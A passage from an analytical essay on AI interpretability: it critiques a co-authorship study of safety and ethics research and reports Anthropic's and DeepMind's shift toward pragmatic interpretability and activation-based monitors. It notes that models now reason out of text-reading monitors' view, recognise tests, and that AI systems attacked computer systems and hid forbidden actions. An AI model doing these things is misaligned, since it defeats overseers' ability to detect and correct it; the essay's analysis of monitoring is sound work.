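More recent measures don't fill the gap. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, compares methods for analysing models, so its scores don't show how well anyone understands a given model. Pu and colleagues report that studies of self-improving AI systems that reuse their own improvement mechanisms measure capability gains more directly than they measure whether constraints hold and human intervention works.

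### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

The communities that study interpretability are part of a larger division between AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers sometimes argue that worrying about human extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now. Safety researchers may find that an engineer can't tell from a call for justice what to change in a model. Both groups care about opaque models, but Roytburg and Miller observe that ethics researchers tend to discuss them in terms of transparency, and safety researchers in terms of interpretability.

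Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division between safety and ethics research through co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score is the share of its safety and ethics keywords that are safety keywords, so 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and 9% mixed.

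They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In it, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random.

The first number is less impressive than it looks, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the collaborations. Two people who write both of their papers together automatically get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Shuffling the labels to estimate chance removes this effect, so some of the difference from chance comes from how the labels are assigned.

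The author labels are also puzzling. Under the stated rule, every paper by a pure safety author scores 1 and every paper by a pure ethics author scores 0, so the two could never have written a paper together. The network includes such collaborations, so its labels must follow a looser rule. The stated rule classes 51% of these authors as mixed, which hardly suggests two isolated communities.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is still 86.4% when the labels are shuffled, so it mostly reflects a few authors in the network having very many collaborators.

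The reachability result is better evidence, and it shows a moderate separation. It would be more informative alongside the same figure for another pair of topics, such as translation and image recognition, because specialists in any two subjects probably co-author papers less often than chance would predict. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether researchers read each other's work. The study leaves out preprints and blogs, where mechanistic researchers published most of their work until 2023.

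Roytburg and Miller suggest that mechanistic interpretability could bring the fields together, because its methods could help with the algorithmic audits that ethics researchers want. One example is the experiments on removing racial bias from hiring decisions by editing activations. However, the companies that develop these methods have recently become more modest about what the methods can do.

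### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

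One reason is that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, monitors that read only text will miss more, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

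The other main reason is that there is now misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision, and they may not be able to learn this from its outputs alone.

Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that do this. However, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

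Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues. The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, and it measured progress by experiment. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's research on whether Claude recognises tests. The two teams' changes are therefore not independent evidence, but it is still significant that both gave up full understanding as their main goal.

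If a list of requirements for trustworthy AI demands that somebody understand how a system works inside, the most capable large language models don't meet that requirement, and two of the teams best placed to change that now have other priorities. Full understanding may still be possible, since Anthropic's reasons for changing priorities include urgency as well as difficulty. The bank's ten-line scorecard already meets the requirement because its staff understand it.

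The change is more encouraging for interpretability as a way of checking other requirements. A monitor for signs of deception needs only a known and acceptable error rate, not a complete account of the model, but that rate is hard to establish. A text translation of a model's activations is a post-hoc explanation, and like LIME's scores it can be clear but wrong. Investigators can compare it with the model's behavior, but they seldom have an independent record of what the model was computing.

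These tools also require access to a model's activations, which a company like Anthropic has and its customers generally don't. A bank that used Claude to assess loan applications could compare approval rates between groups by itself. To learn anything from the model's internals, it would have to rely on what Anthropic reported or on an auditor to whom Anthropic had given access.
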